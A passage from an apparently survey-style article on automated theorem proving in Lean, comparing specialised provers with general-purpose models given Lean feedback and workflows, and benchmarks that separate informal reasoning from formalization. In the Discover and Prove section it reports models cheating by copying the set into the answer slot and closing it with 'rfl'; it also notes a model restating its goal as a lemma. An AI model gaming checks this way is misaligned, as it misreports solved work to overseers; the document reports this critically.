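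Formal and informal systems may also have improved at the same time partly because they use the same training methods, without one depending on the other. OpenAI attributes its result to reinforcement learning and longer computation, both of which AlphaProof had used a year earlier, with Lean's proof checks determining the reward.

Seed-Prover writes whole proofs and revises them, while Aristotle builds a proof step by step, but both use informal reasoning to break problems into lemmas and both learn from Lean's feedback. The Harmonic team sees this as convergence and concludes that the combination is crucial for advanced formal reasoning. The similarity suggests that the choice between whole proofs and single steps matters less than it once seemed. But two successful systems that share a combination of methods can't show that each method is necessary, and AlphaProof had come within a point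 of gold without informal decomposition.

AlphaProof is good evidence against a strong version of the dependence claim. Its formal training and search proved very hard problems without an informal argument to translate, although it needed language models to supply the training problems and the answers. Later systems with informal plans needed far less computation. BFS-Prover-V2 showed a similar pattern on easier problems, with its trained search solving most of them alone and a general-purpose planner helping mainly with the rest.

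## General-purpose models with Lean tools and no specialised prover

Hilbert and Aristotle both rely on a model trained to write Lean, so their results can't show how far a general-purpose model would get without one. From mid-2025, several groups left out the trained prover and gave a general-purpose model Lean's error messages, a search engine for Mathlib and a workflow for choosing what to attempt next. Researchers have now compared one model with and without these tools, and several models with the same tools, and found that both the tools and the choice of model have large effects.

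### Repairing first, splitting later

ByteDance released Delta Prover, an early system of this kind, in July 2025, the same month as Seed-Prover. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* describes the system, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training.

Delta Prover first asks the model for a complete proof. The prompt explains Lean's formatting, describes useful tactics such as `linarith` and `ring`, and specifies Lean 4, because models often wrote code for the older, incompatible Lean 3. If Lean rejects the proof, the next prompt contains the failed proof, the error message and the unfinished goal. When the error involves an unknown name, Delta Prover also looks up real theorems with similar names.

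If the model uses up its repair attempts without finding a proof, it writes an informal plan and translates it into a formal sketch. The team built a small language on top of Lean that extracts the subgoals and reassembles their proofs. Each subgoal goes through the same repair loop. If some remain unproved, the model gets a list of them and revises the sketch.

Delta Prover solved 95.9% of miniF2F and Gemini alone solved 49.1%, both with a limit of 16,384 calls per problem, though a call that includes a failed proof and its errors processes more text. In a separate test with 1,024 calls, which varied the number of repairs allowed per attempt, longer chains of repairs generally solved more problems than more fresh starts did.

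Repairs alone failed after 1,024 calls on the 2019 IMO problem that DSP+ had solved with BFS-Prover's help. Gemini solved it without a specialised prover by decomposing it into 83 subgoals and proving each in about four calls, or roughly 332 in total.

### A coding agent as the prover

*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed loop with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit files, run commands and choose its next action. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5 and connected to Lean. The model can inspect the goal at any line of a proof, test several tactics at one point, and search Lean libraries with a question in English. When it gets stuck, it can ask other language models for advice.

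One of the system's tools uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to write informal proofs. Gemini drafts a solution and then, in a separate role, looks for mistakes in it. If the draft fails any of three independent checks, Gemini revises it, for up to 20 rounds.

Liu and colleagues tested the agent on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, with internet search switched off. It solved four without the informal prover and 11 with it, missing only A5. That problem depends on a lemma that alternating permutations, whose terms rise and fall in turn, are the most numerous of a certain kind. The agent kept getting stuck on the lemma, and Liu and colleagues suspected that its context had grown too long for it to follow instructions. They gave the lemma to a separate agent with a fresh context, which got an informal hint from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and formalized it, completing the last of the 12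 problems.

The jump from four to 11 is one of the largest effects of informal reasoning in the field, but the informal prover also added a second strong model and more computation. A test on problem B4 kept the number of calls equal and changed only how Gemini used them. The agent finished the Lean proof within five rounds when Gemini revised its informal proof in response to criticism, but still had no proof after ten when Gemini wrote a new solution each time. This suggests that the quality of the informal proof matters, though the test covered only one problem.

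Liu and colleagues budgeted about $50 each for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, or about $1,800 for the whole competition.

Outside competitions, a mathematician and a Lean expert worked with the agent to formalize a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, producing more than 8,000 lines of Lean in under two weeks. At one point the agent failed completely because of a conversion between real numbers and nonnegative real numbers, which no informal proof would mention. At another, it noticed that a lemma was false in dimension zero and added an assumption to make it true. Adding assumptions is helpful when experts review the statements, but on a benchmark it would mean proving an easier theorem.

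*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) simplifies the setup further, giving its agent, AxProverBase, only Lean's feedback, a compact memory and simple search tools. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists AxProverBase's PutnamBench score as 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.5 and one run per problem, at an average cost of $12.60. ByteDance's agentic prover for Seed-Prover 1.5 solved almost the same share, 359 of 660 problems, after long reinforcement learning in Lean. The specialised OProver reached 11.3%, although its model is much smaller.

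### Planning with a graph of goals

An agent that chooses its own next action can lose track of a long proof. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an explicit record of what remains to be proved.

LEAP first tries to prove the goal directly. The model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises the result using Lean's error messages. If that fails, it writes an informal blueprint that reduces the goal to several lemmas, then turns the blueprint into a Lean sketch in which only the new lemmas may contain `sorry`. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the goal. A language model then reviews the lemmas and rejects the plan if they are irrelevant or no easier than the goal.

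Accepted plans go into a graph. The inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 can illustrate its structure. One plan completes the square, and it needs two lemmas: the identity and the fact that the completed square is not negative. Another plan uses the discriminant, and it needs the calculation

10² − 4 · 28 · 1 = −12

and a lemma that a quadratic with a positive leading coefficient and a negative discriminant is always positive. To prove the theorem, LEAP needs only one of the plans to succeed, but within that plan it must prove every lemma. If two plans need the same lemma, they share one entry in the graph, so LEAP proves it once.

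Kung and colleagues tested lemma sharing on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 30 Basic and 30 Advanced Olympiad-style problems that Lean experts formalized by hand. A version of LEAP that stored its plans as a tree, without shared lemmas, solved 22 Basic and 12 Advanced problems. The full version solved 25 Basic and 17 Advanced problems.

The reviewer was tested on only one problem, Putnam 2025 A5. LEAP solved it in two runs with the reviewer and failed in eight without it. In one failed attempt, the model expanded the definitions in a goal, then contracted them and proposed the original goal as a new lemma. Lean accepted this sketch because nothing in it was false.

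Chung and colleagues also use a graph, but their system, Goedel-Architect, plans the whole proof at the start and revises the whole plan after each round of failures. Several of them had worked on Goedel-Prover-V2, but here they use DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open general-purpose model, for every Lean proof. The model attempts the lemmas in parallel and is given only the earlier results that each lemma may use. If it fails to prove a lemma, it must report whether the lemma looks false or merely too hard, and suggest a fix. It can also prove that a lemma is false, as it did on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems.

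A 1985 Putnam problem shows how a failed proof attempt can improve the plan. One lemma said that a polynomial of degree five with leading coefficient 1 and five distinct integer roots must have at least three nonzero coefficients. The model used its budget on details and stopped without proving the lemma, but its report contained the right argument. If the polynomial had at most two nonzero coefficients, it would be X⁵ or X⁵ + aXᵏ with a not zero.

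- X⁵ has only the root 0.
- If k ≥ 2, X² divides the polynomial, so 0 is a repeated root.
- If k = 1, the polynomial is X(X⁴ + a), which has at most three integer roots.
- If k = 0, X⁵ + a has at most one integer root.

The next plan had a lemma for each case, and the model proved them all. So the prover produced an informal argument while failing to write a formal proof, and the workflow kept the argument.

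*MechMath* (Qiu, Cao et al., 2026) starts from a failed Lean proof instead of a plan. It finds the innermost error, replaces the faulty part with `sorry` and runs Lean again, repeating this until Lean accepts the file. One mistake can cause many error messages further down, so deleting everything with an error would throw away good code. The remaining gaps become subgoals. DSP+ repaired its sketches in a similar way, but MechMath applies the method to complete proofs and uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to fill the gaps.

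Qiu and colleagues compared MechMath with simpler methods on the first four Putnam 2025 problems, allowing 128 model calls for each. Starting again after every failure solved none of the problems, repeatedly correcting the same proof solved three, and MechMath solved all four. On A4, which the last two methods both solved, repeated correction cost $55.70 and MechMath cost $19.90.

### The same model with and without tools

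Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, ran four models at three levels of support. At the lowest level, the model only answers a prompt. At the next, it works inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An older OpenAI model, also called Codex, wrote the sketches in Draft, Sketch, and Prove. The highest level, HOA, adds a library of lemmas from earlier proofs and a reviewer that isn't shown the first model's reasoning and returns specific objections.

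The table sets their results for two of the models beside the comparisons from the other systems. Each row keeps the model fixed.

| Model | Problems | Model alone | Lean feedback or coding tools | Full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | miniF2F test set | 49.1% | – | 95.9% (Delta Prover) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | miniF2F test set | 67.6% | 97.1% | 99.2% (Goedel-Architect) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 200 from PutnamBench | 6.5% | 54.5% | 76.0% (Goedel-Architect) |
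| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lean-IMO-Bench, Basic | 20.0% | 36.6% | 83.3% (LEAP) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Putnam 2025 | 0% | – | 100% (LEAP), 92% (MechMath) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 from PutnamBench | 6% | 92% | 100% (HOA) |
| Kimi K3 | 50 from PutnamBench | 2% | 8% | 94% (HOA) |

The rows use different amounts of computation. One run of a full workflow can call the model hundreds of times, and Zhang and colleagues describe their PutnamBench comparison as provisional. But more computation alone does not explain the gains well. On its own, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the Putnam 2025 problems in 128 attempts each. On Lean-IMO-Bench, it solved more problems with one attempt and up to 20 revisions than with 128 separate attempts. Chung and colleagues measured token use on PutnamBench and found that Goedel-Architect solved half of the 200 problems within about 7 million tokens per problem, while the same model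 with only Lean feedback and search needed several times as many tokens to solve half.

Feedback alone did not help every model. With it, Gemini solved 11 of the 30 Basic problems, up from six, while the specialised Goedel-Prover-V2 solved two, down from three. Kung and colleagues infer that a prover needs general skills, such as following instructions and interpreting errors, to benefit from feedback. But Goedel-Prover-V2 solved only one fewer problem, and OProver shows that training can teach a specialised model to use feedback well.

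The workflow also matters when the model stays the same and every workflow has tools. On the Basic problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 36.6% in Hilbert, 43.3% in a version of Numina-Lean-Agent and 83.3% in LEAP. Hilbert scored lowest even though it also used Goedel-Prover-V2. Kung and colleagues built both LEAP and the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable. Chung and colleagues did find a similar pattern on miniF2F. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both of its roles, Hilbert proved 83.6% of the problems in one run, well below Goedel-Architect's 99.2%. The original Hilbert had also reached 99.2%, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialised prover. Hilbert's design may therefore depend more on a trained prover, or on a stronger reasoner, than newer designs do.

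### Different models in the same workflow

A model's score without tools is a poor guide to what it can prove with them. Without tools, the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested each solved between zero and three of the 50 PutnamBench problems. Inside HOA, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 50, Kimi K3 solved 47, GLM-5.3 solved 25 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 13.

With Codex but without the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol solves 46 problems and no other model solves more than four. Some of this gap may come from pairing OpenAI's model with OpenAI's coding agent, since Kimi K3 nearly catches up when it has the full workflow.

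Qiu and colleagues found a similarly sharp divide when they changed the model in MechMath. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each solved all four test problems, while DeepSeek 3.2, Seed 2.0 Pro and Kimi K2.5 each solved one. Qiu and colleagues attribute the failures to weaker Lean skills rather than weaker mathematics, which makes it harder to predict a model's formal results from its general ability.

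On Lean-IMO-Bench, Numina-Lean-Agent scored 76.7% on the Basic half and 43.3% on the Advanced half with Claude Opus 4.5, and 43.3% and 23.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Liu and colleagues had designed the agent around Claude Code, and the Claude version could also consult Gemini. LEAP's scores varied much less with the model. In brief single tests on the Basic half, it scored 86.6% with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash and 90.0% with Claude Opus 4.5 advised by Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 83.3% in the main experiment, a difference of one or two problems.

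With a strong workflow, a smaller model can also outperform a larger one. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 26% of its PutnamBench problems inside HOA, while the smaller V4-Flash solved 76% inside Goedel-Architect. The problem samples and budgets were different, but a gap this wide is a reason not to credit either the model or the workflow alone.

### When an informal proof helps

LEAP always reasons informally before it writes Lean, but Kung and colleagues also tested whether a correct informal proof would help Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own. With 128 attempts, the model solved 20.0% of the Basic problems and 3.3% of the Advanced ones, with or without the informal proof. They conclude that the bottleneck was writing valid Lean rather than finding the argument.

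Informal proofs become much more useful once a model has Lean's feedback and can divide the work. Chung and colleagues took nine problems that Goedel-Architect had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each and gave it informal proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the same model, settings and approximate number of runs, it solved all nine. Because they chose problems the system had failed on, the result can't show how often informal proofs help in general, but going from none solved to all nine is hard to attribute to luck.

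This is unusually direct evidence for the dependence claim, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the Lean in both conditions and the only addition was mathematics in prose from another general-purpose model. Informal proofs by DeepSeek's own models also seemed to help. Together with up to four attempts per problem, they raised Goedel-Architect's PutnamBench total from 508 to 597 of 672.

The version without an informal proof still does some informal reasoning, because its instructions require a plain-language proof sketch for every lemma. So Chung and colleagues were comparing a complete argument prepared in advance with sketches the model writes while planning in Lean.

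On easier problems, a separate informal proof may not be worth its cost. When Qiu and colleagues removed it from MechMath, the cost of Putnam problem A1 fell from $4.21 to $3.90. But the cost of A4 nearly doubled, from $10.50 to $20.50, and MechMath could no longer solve A2.

### What the models had already seen

All of these models were trained on some Lean, as Delta Prover's trouble with Lean 3 shows, so none is strictly free of formal training. The ByteDance team says there is little Lean code available and puts the largest collection of Lean 4 code at 0.13 billion tokens, about 0.1% of a typical code training set. But developers can also generate Lean proofs and train on them, as the makers of specialised provers do, and companies rarely publish enough detail to rule this out.

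Srinivasan and Patawar (2026), in *LAMP*, provide a partial check by using combinatorics on words, the study of sequences of symbols, which Mathlib doesn't cover. They wrote a small Lean library for the subject and 90 theorems to test provers on. One concept in the subject is a border, a string that appears at both the start and end of a word. For example, "abcab" has length 5 and the border "ab" has length 2, so the word repeats with period 5 − 2 = 3.

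LAMP proved 96.7% of the theorems, compared with 58.9% for a general-purpose model without its workflow and between 1.1% and 8.9% for specialised provers. LAMP puts the new library's source code into the prompts and has separate agents for planning and for writing Lean. Removing either the tools or the separation between agents lowered the share of theorems proved by about 12 percentage points.

The models could not have memorized Lean proofs from a library that didn't exist when they were trained, so the result suggests that general-purpose models adapt better to unfamiliar definitions. They could still use their general knowledge of Lean, though, because the library represents words as lists, which are common in Lean. Other researchers had also already formalized much of the subject in Isabelle.

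Leaks of solutions into training data are a separate concern, especially now that several teams have published Lean proofs of PutnamBench problems. A leak could raise every score in a row of the earlier table, and might raise the scores with tools more, because a model that has memorized a prose solution could use Lean's feedback to formalize it.

Recent competitions are a safer test. Qiu and colleagues report a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 months before the Putnam competition whose problems MechMath and LEAP solved. Goedel-Architect solved three of the six problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the training cutoff of every model it used, but it needed an informal proof from Gemini for each. In its default mode, it had solved seven of the 12 Putnam 2025 problems, or 58%, compared with 75.6% of PutnamBench as a whole. The gap could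 mean that the older problems leaked into training data, but 12 problems are too few to tell.

Costs make the comparisons even harder. Chung and colleagues spent $294 on all 672 PutnamBench problems, or $0.44 each, and estimate that one run of Hilbert would cost about $244 per problem. Some of the saving comes from DeepSeek's low prices rather than the method. Qiu and colleagues report an average of $18.50 per problem for the 11 Putnam 2025 problems that MechMath solved, compared with $72.70 for Numina-Lean-Agent on the same problems. The Numina-Lean-Agent figure comes from approximate budgets, so its actual spending may have been lower.

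Running times are also hard to compare. LEAP took 822 minutes in total for the 12 problems and Numina-Lean-Agent took 3,889, but Numina-Lean-Agent ran every operation in sequence and used a different model.

### The position in October 2026

By October 2026, PutnamBench no longer separated the best systems. Zhang and colleagues report that HOA with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 672 of 672 problems, and they list the same score for Harmonic. They list 668 for Logical Intelligence's Aleph prover with GPT-5.2, though the company has since claimed all 672. Mistral's prover has 658, Goedel-Architect 642 and Seed-Prover 1.5 581. Systems with and without their own models trained for formal proving are now at or near the top.

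Lean-Eval, a collection of research-level theorems, leaves more room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues rank HOA first, with 251 of 304 theorems proved, ahead of AxiomProver with 246, Aristotle with 162 and Seed-Prover with 156. The official entry for GPT-5.6 without HOA lists 112. On 100 of the theorems, GPT-5.6 in Codex stopped making progress at 34 proofs after about 30 hours, while HOA kept finding proofs and reached 63 over 150 hours. HOA used much more computation, but the plateau suggests that extra time would have helped the simpler agent little.

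These standings don't show which training methods work best, because the companies behind AxiomProver and Aristotle keep their systems closed and the entries had no common budget. Zhang and colleagues also say they can't rule out contamination, since the training data of closed models are largely undocumented.

HOA also solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, both with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Kimi K3, an open model, using Lean statements from the company Axiom Math. The researchers ran this test themselves and it was not an official entry, but each proof had to pass comparator. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, did not need HOA for these problems, since it also solved all six in Codex without it. Kimi K3 solved four without HOA.

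General-purpose models have also proved problems from outside competitions. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, LEAP proved nine of Paul Erdős's problems in Lean without reference proofs or web search. Kung and colleagues chose these nine because AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that uses specialised models for its Lean steps, had already solved them. The result therefore does not show that LEAP would do as well on the full collection that AlphaProof Nexus attempted.

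Zhang and colleagues also cite a resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI's system formalized in Lean. OpenAI has not released both the model and the complete software around it, so outsiders can't judge how much formal training contributed. The same is true of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, many with Lean proofs. Their value as evidence depends on how many main theorems have complete Lean proofs, and on whether people outside OpenAI have compared the formal statements with the manuscripts.

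The experiments with fixed models support the dependence claim against one rival explanation, that a prover needs specialised training to do well. They give much less support to the idea that tools are a minor addition, since GPT-5.6 Sol proves only three of 50 PutnamBench problems when it has to write Lean unaided. General-purpose models now supply both the mathematics and the Lean code, but they do so reliably only with feedback from Lean on their mistakes. The largest unknown is how much Lean their developers included in their training.

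## Benchmarks that test informal reasoning and formalization separately

A prover that fails on a theorem may have missed the key idea, or it may have found a correct informal proof and failed to write it in Lean. Most benchmarks count both as the same failure. The AIME comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was a small attempt to separate them, and four larger evaluations separate them better. One withholds the answer, another has experts grade the informal proof, and two give the prover an informal proof it didn't write and test whether it helps.

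### Finding the answer before proving it

One miniF2F problem, from the 1962 IMO, is to find all real numbers x for which

√(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2.

The answer is −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8. The Lean theorem in miniF2F already contains these bounds, so the prover doesn't have to find them. The prover also only has to show that every solution lies within the bounds, while a contestant would also have to show that every number within them is a solution.

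Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, call this Easy Mode. In Hard Mode, the Lean file has one gap for the answer and another for the proof. For the 1962 problem, it looks roughly like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable abbrev answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem imo_1962_p2 :
    {x : ℝ | 0 ≤ 3 - x ∧ 0 ≤ x + 1 ∧
      1 / 2 < Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1)} = answer := by
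  sorry
```

PutnamBench and CombiBench already had versions without answers. Lean experts made such versions for miniF2F and for FIMO, a set of 149 problems from IMO shortlists.

Lean can't check whether an answer is useful. A prover could copy the set on the left of the equation into the first gap and fill the second with `rfl`, which proves that a thing equals itself. Lean would accept the proof even though the prover hadn't solved the inequality. Liu, Yin and colleagues often saw this kind of cheating when a model could see both gaps, and they removed such proofs by hand.

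In their own system, the general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b solves the problem in prose, checks and corrects its solution up to 30 times, and writes the answer into the Lean statement. Goedel-Prover-V2 then receives the completed statement, without the informal argument, and gets 32 attempts to prove it.

The table shows how many problems Goedel-Prover-V2 proved when it was given the answer, when gpt-oss-120b had to find the answer, and when Goedel-Prover-V2 had to find the answer and write the proof itself.

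| Benchmark | Problems | Answer given | gpt-oss-120b finds it | Prover finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 244 | 215 | 201 | 57 |
| PutnamBench | 660 | 43 | 36 | 23 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| FIMO | 149 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The drop from 215 to 57 solved problems on miniF2F shows how much informal reasoning the usual score leaves out. Even 57 overstates how well the prover finds answers, because about 50 of the problems have no answer to withhold. The full system solved 33 of those. If the prover alone did equally well on them, it found both the answer and the proof for only about 24 problems, compared with 168 for the full system. Part of the difference may come from the unfamiliar format, since provers train on theorems with a single gap to fill.

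Most of the loss disappears when a general-purpose model finds the answers. gpt-oss-120b answered every miniF2F question correctly, so wrong answers can't explain the remaining drop from 215 to 201. The new statements are stricter, which is a likelier cause. Liu, Yin and colleagues also repaired about 15 faulty statements, including some that covered only part of the original question.

PutnamBench has 340 problems that require finding an answer. gpt-oss-120b answered 293 of them (86%) correctly, but the system proved only 19. Assuming that those 19 all had correct answers, 274 of the system's 321 failures were on problems that gpt-oss-120b had answered correctly.

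Liu, Yin and colleagues have good evidence for their conclusion that formal reasoning is the bottleneck. However, a model can reach a correct answer without a proof by guessing from small cases, as Gemini did for AlphaProof. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often gpt-oss-120b had a complete argument, and it may include answers that were in the model's training data.

### Correct on paper, wrong in Lean

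Somebody has to read a model's informal proofs to learn how often they are correct. In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians do this for problems in abstract and commutative algebra. The problem sets are FATE-M, which has 150 textbook exercises, the graduate-level FATE-H, and the harder FATE-X. PhD students and postdocs in algebra, given two and a half hours for five problems, solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they attempted and 21% of the FATE-X problems.

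The models wrote complete Lean proofs without tools or feedback. Every model whose reasoning was visible first worked out an informal proof, even when not told to, and then translated it into Lean. Experts graded the informal proof from one attempt per problem, and Lean checked 64 attempts.

| Model | FATE-H, informal | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, informal | FATE-X, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (general-purpose) | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
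| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

This is the clearest measurement of the gap because the same models wrote informal and formal proofs of the same theorems. The gap may be even larger than the table shows, since the Lean scores allow 64 times as many attempts and DeepSeek-R1 did better in prose when it didn't have to write Lean afterwards. *FormalProofBench* (2026) warns that informal solutions can hide mistakes that human graders miss, so grading errors could make the gap look larger than it is. But nearly all of R1's 71 accepted proofs would have to be wrong to close it.

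Lean experts then looked for errors in the FATE-H attempts that had a correct informal proof. R1 made 71 of these attempts and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made 39. One attempt can contain several kinds of error.

| Error | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misused Mathlib theorems and definitions | 70 of 71 | 35 of 39 |
| Mistakes in Lean's syntax, types or proof structure | 70 of 71 | 36 of 39 |
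| Leftover `sorry`, repetition, unmatched brackets and similar faults | 18 of 71 | 19 of 39 |
| Lean proof departs from the informal proof | 0 of 71 | 3 of 39 |

R1 also changed the opening lines of the Lean file in 63 of its attempts, but correcting those lines could have saved at most one proof, because the other 70 also had errors involving Mathlib. As the last row shows, the models nearly always tried to formalize the argument they had found, so the failures came from expressing it in Lean. Jiang, He and colleagues suggest giving the models a search tool for Mathlib, which later systems have.

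Writing Lean occasionally improved the mathematics. For a problem about a group with 1,785 elements, R1 counted the identity and the elements of prime order and set the total equal to 1,785. This leaves out elements of composite order, such as order 15. R1 corrected the omission in its informal proof only after trying to define the count in Lean.

Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 helps test the dependence claim, because both began as the same base model. R1 was then trained in general reasoning, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in Lean. On FATE-M, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 62.7% in Lean, against 34.7% for R1. In prose, it did much worse than R1 on both harder sets, and about as well as DeepSeek-V3, a third model from the same base. Formal training had taught it to write Lean but had not made it noticeably better at mathematics.

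Jiang, He and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models do when an argument fails. R1 could sometimes find the flaw and repair it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tended to write that it was starting over and then repeat the same logic, and it sometimes concluded that the problem must be wrong. The researchers recommend using one model for the informal proof and another for its translation, as Hilbert and Seed-Prover 1.5 do.

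Seed-Prover 1.5 soon improved on the scores of zero. With tools and far more computation, it proved at least as many of these theorems in Lean as R1 had solved in prose. The gap FATE found between informal and formal proving therefore applies to whole-proof models working alone in 2025.

### When a supplied solution lowers the score

If a model's main difficulty is writing Lean, giving it an informal proof may not help much. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can even hurt the model's performance.

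FormalMATH contains 5,560 Lean statements, from school competitions to undergraduate mathematics. Yu and colleagues used 425 of them to compare three conditions: writing Lean directly, writing informal reasoning first, and following a supplied solution. They tested two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the predecessor of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which were the only available models trained for all three conditions. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other also had reinforcement learning. Each had up to 3,200 attempts per problem.

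| Version | Lean only | Own reasoning | Supplied solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| With reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |

With a supplied solution, both versions scored lower than with the model's own reasoning but higher than with no informal reasoning. The losses of 1.4 and 0.5 points amount to about six and two problems, too few to support the paper's claim that guidance and success are inversely related.

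Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between informal steps and Lean tactics. A person may cover ten cases in a sentence, while the prover has to state each one. Yu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. It averaged 1.93 with the model's own reasoning and 5.07 with supplied solutions. This fits their explanation, but models generally predict their own wording better than other people's, so higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean the model was confused.

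Their main example supports a simpler explanation. The theorem is that no integers x and y satisfy

x³ + y⁴ = 7.

The supplied solution claims that, after division by 7, a cube leaves remainder 0, 1 or 6, a fourth power leaves 0, 1 or 2, and no sum of the two leaves the same remainder as 7. The prover followed this argument and failed. More detail in Lean could not have fixed the proof, because the argument is wrong, although Yu and colleagues call it correct at a high level. The number 7 leaves remainder 0, and so do 0 + 0 and 6 + 1. The list for fourth powers is also incomplete, because 3⁴ = 81 leaves 4.

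When the model produced its own reasoning, it divided by 13 instead. A cube then leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12, and a fourth power leaves 0, 1, 3 or 9. None of the 20 combinations leaves 7, so the theorem follows. In this case the prover did better without the supplied solution because that solution was bad. One example can't show how often this happened, but an experiment on the value of informal proofs needs to use correct proofs.

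*MathCoPilot* (2026) describes a later test of three general-purpose models, one each from the Gemini, GPT and Claude Opus families, on 21 FormalMATH problems. Writing an informal proof before the Lean proof raised the success rate by 19 points (four problems) for Opus and 14 points (three problems) for each of the other two. The models wrote the informal proofs themselves, so the result agrees with the gain that FormalMATH found from a model's own reasoning but doesn't show whether supplied solutions help.

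Supplied proofs helped Goedel-Architect, which had Lean's feedback, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro when it wrote whole Lean proofs on its own. The provers in the FormalMATH experiment also had to write each proof in one go, without seeing Lean's errors or working on one lemma at a time. The FormalMATH finding therefore seems to hold for whole-proof models without tools, and there is little reason to extend it to agents.

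### An informal proof, a sketch or neither

*Live Lean Triathlon*, by Cao, Qiu and colleagues, tests agents with and without supplied proofs. Their organisation, Project Numina, collected 110 theorems, most of them well known enough to appear on Wikipedia, and avoided any that already had formal proofs online. An agent attempts each theorem under three conditions: with only the formal statement, with the statement and an informal proof, called a blueprint, and with a formal sketch.

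One example is the Banach–Mazur theorem, which implies that every separable real Banach space has an exact copy inside the space of continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1. The blueprint divides the proof into lemmas in ordinary language, including one about embedding compact metrizable spaces. The sketch states such lemmas in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each proof. An agent therefore has to translate the lemmas into Lean before proving them if it is given the blueprint, but not if it is given the sketch.

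Cao, Qiu and colleagues tested an updated version of Numina-Lean-Agent on 20 of the theorems. With Claude Opus 4.7, it proved 8 (40%) from the bare statement and 14 (70%) when given either the informal proof or the sketch. It reached 70% much faster and more cheaply with the sketch. So for Claude, translating the informal proof took time and money but didn't reduce the number of theorems it could eventually prove.

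Neither a sketch nor a blueprint raised the number of theorems DeepSeek V4 Pro proved, and the help may have lowered it. With either one, DeepSeek proved about as many theorems as Claude, at lower cost but much more slowly. Given only the theorem statement, it eventually proved more than Claude did with a sketch. The paper's conclusion that structural guidance is necessary therefore applies only to Claude, which tended to stop early on difficult proofs. The smaller model Leanstral proved very few theorems under any condition, though it filled some of the gaps in the sketches.

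The bare statement condition also allows more informal reasoning than its name suggests. The published prompt lets the agent call an informal prover, ask Gemini for advice and read a file of hints. Web search was off, but proofs of well-known theorems are in textbooks and probably in the models' training data. DeepSeek may have had little use for a blueprint because it could already recall or reconstruct the proof.

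Unlike the FormalMATH solutions, the blueprints had been revised to make them easier to formalize. Project Numina had an agent try to formalize the proofs, and whenever it failed because of a gap or an ambiguity, the team rewrote the text and split the argument into smaller lemmas. Claude's gain therefore shows the effect of carefully prepared informal proofs, and a typical textbook proof would probably help less.

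With only 20 theorems, small differences between the conditions would mean little, but Claude's gain of six theorems is large. Its best score of 14 may partly reflect the choice of theorems. Cao, Qiu and colleagues deliberately included several that had no complete formal proof, probably six judging by the length of the Lean files. Claude may have proved exactly the 14 theorems that the team had already formalized.

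### How the bottleneck depends on the mathematics

For competition problems, the evidence suggests that the main difficulty is writing the Lean proof. On miniF2F, gpt-oss-120b found every answer, and on PutnamBench it had already found the right answer to most of the problems it failed. Better informal reasoning would have changed few of these results unless it also produced arguments that are easier to formalize.

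Informal reasoning and formalization both become harder in advanced algebra. R1's informal score fell from 95% on FATE-M to 71% on FATE-H and 33% on FATE-X. Even with perfect translation into Lean, R1 would have failed on two thirds of FATE-X, and the specialised provers, which scored 9% or less on informal proofs, would have failed on nearly all of it.

Gaps in Mathlib make formal proofs harder without affecting informal ones. In FATE-X, 38 of the 100 problems need definitions that Mathlib lacked, such as Gorenstein rings, with an average of 2.4 new definitions each. The benchmark supplies these definitions but not the basic facts about them, so a prover has to prove facts that a mathematician could cite from a textbook. Jiang, He and colleagues found that the models rarely even stated such lemmas.

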